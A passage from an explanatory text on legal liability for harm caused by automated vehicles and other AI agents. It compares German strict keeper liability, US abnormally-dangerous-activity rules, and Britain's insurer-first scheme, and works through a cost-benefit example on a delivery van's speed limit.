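Even with a presumption, the parties still have to argue about whether there was a defect, but some laws avoid that argument. In Germany, the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner or operator, must compensate anyone injured by its operation unless the cause was force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event. The victim does not have to prove a fault in the driving or the vehicle, and the keeper must carry insurance. For automated vehicles, the law caps liability for deaths and injuries at €10 million per accident. The woman could therefore claim against the delivery company without investigating the network herself, though her compensation would be reduced for her own carelessness.

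American law has a similar rule for abnormally dangerous activities. A company that uses explosives must pay for the injuries they cause even if it took every reasonable precaution. The rule normally excludes common activities, so it does not cover driving, and a court would probably not apply it to a delivery van either.

The best argument for such liability concerns precautions that a victim cannot prove were necessary. A dusk speed limit would cost the van fleet $7 million a year and prevent five injuries worth $15 million. If every victim could prove that the missing limit was a defect and had caused her injury, the company would adopt it. But if only 40 per cent of them could, omitting the limit would cost the company less than adopting it:

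0.40 × $15 million = $6 million

If the company had to pay for every pedestrian its vans injured, it would owe $24 million a year without the limit. With the limit, it would pay $9 million for the three remaining injuries and $7 million for the limit itself, or $16 million in all. It would choose the limit, and no court would have to examine the design. This assumes the company can judge the benefit of a precaution, but it has much better data than the people it injures.

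The main objection is that the rule could discourage products that are safer than the alternatives. With the speed limit, the vans injure three people a year on routes where human drivers would injure 20. If the vans' operator paid for every injury and human drivers paid only when they were careless, the vans would cost more in compensation only where courts blamed the drivers for fewer than three of the 20 injuries. Courts would probably blame the drivers more often than that, so the objection is weak here. Germany avoids the problem by applying the same basic rule to the keepers of ordinary cars.

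The objection is stronger in medicine. Suppose a diagnostic agent finds 50 tumours a year that doctors would have missed, and misses ten that they would have found. If the developer had to pay for the ten but earned nothing extra for the 50, the developer might withdraw a product that saves lives. Liability without a defect is also difficult to apply to chatbots. A van's part in an injury is obvious when it hits someone, but when a person dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, a court needs some idea of what the chatbot should have done differently, which brings back the question of defect.

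### Britain's insurer-first scheme

In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of an automated vehicle to compensate anyone injured in an accident the vehicle causes while driving itself. The vehicle need not be defective or the sole cause of the accident. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognised as able to drive themselves safely, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides a new system for authorising them.

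If the jury's earlier division of fault applied, the delivery company's insurer would pay the woman $7.2 million and could then seek $4.5 million from the developer. The insurer would have to prove that the developer was negligent or that the van was defective, so it would still face the questions about networks and causation. But it is better placed to answer them than the woman, who has urgent medical bills and knows only about her own crash, because it can afford experts and may hold data from hundreds of similar crashes.

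Proving a defect may still cost the insurer more than it would recover. In that case the insurer will bear the loss and raise the delivery company's premiums. The developer will then be affected only if customers switch to safer vans, which gives it a weaker incentive than a direct claim would. Britain's general product liability statute, which dates from 1987, makes recovery harder because it does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, began a review of that law in 2025.

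The EU's Directive could make a similar arrangement work better. It lets someone who has taken over an injured person's rights bring that person's claim, and insurers often take over those rights after they pay out. A German insurer that compensated the woman could therefore use the disclosure rules and presumptions against the developer.

Insurer-first compensation is much harder to extend to other AI agents. Britain added it to an existing system of compulsory motor insurance, but users of chatbots or office assistants generally do not have to insure them. A legislature would first have to decide who must buy insurance and which injuries it should cover.
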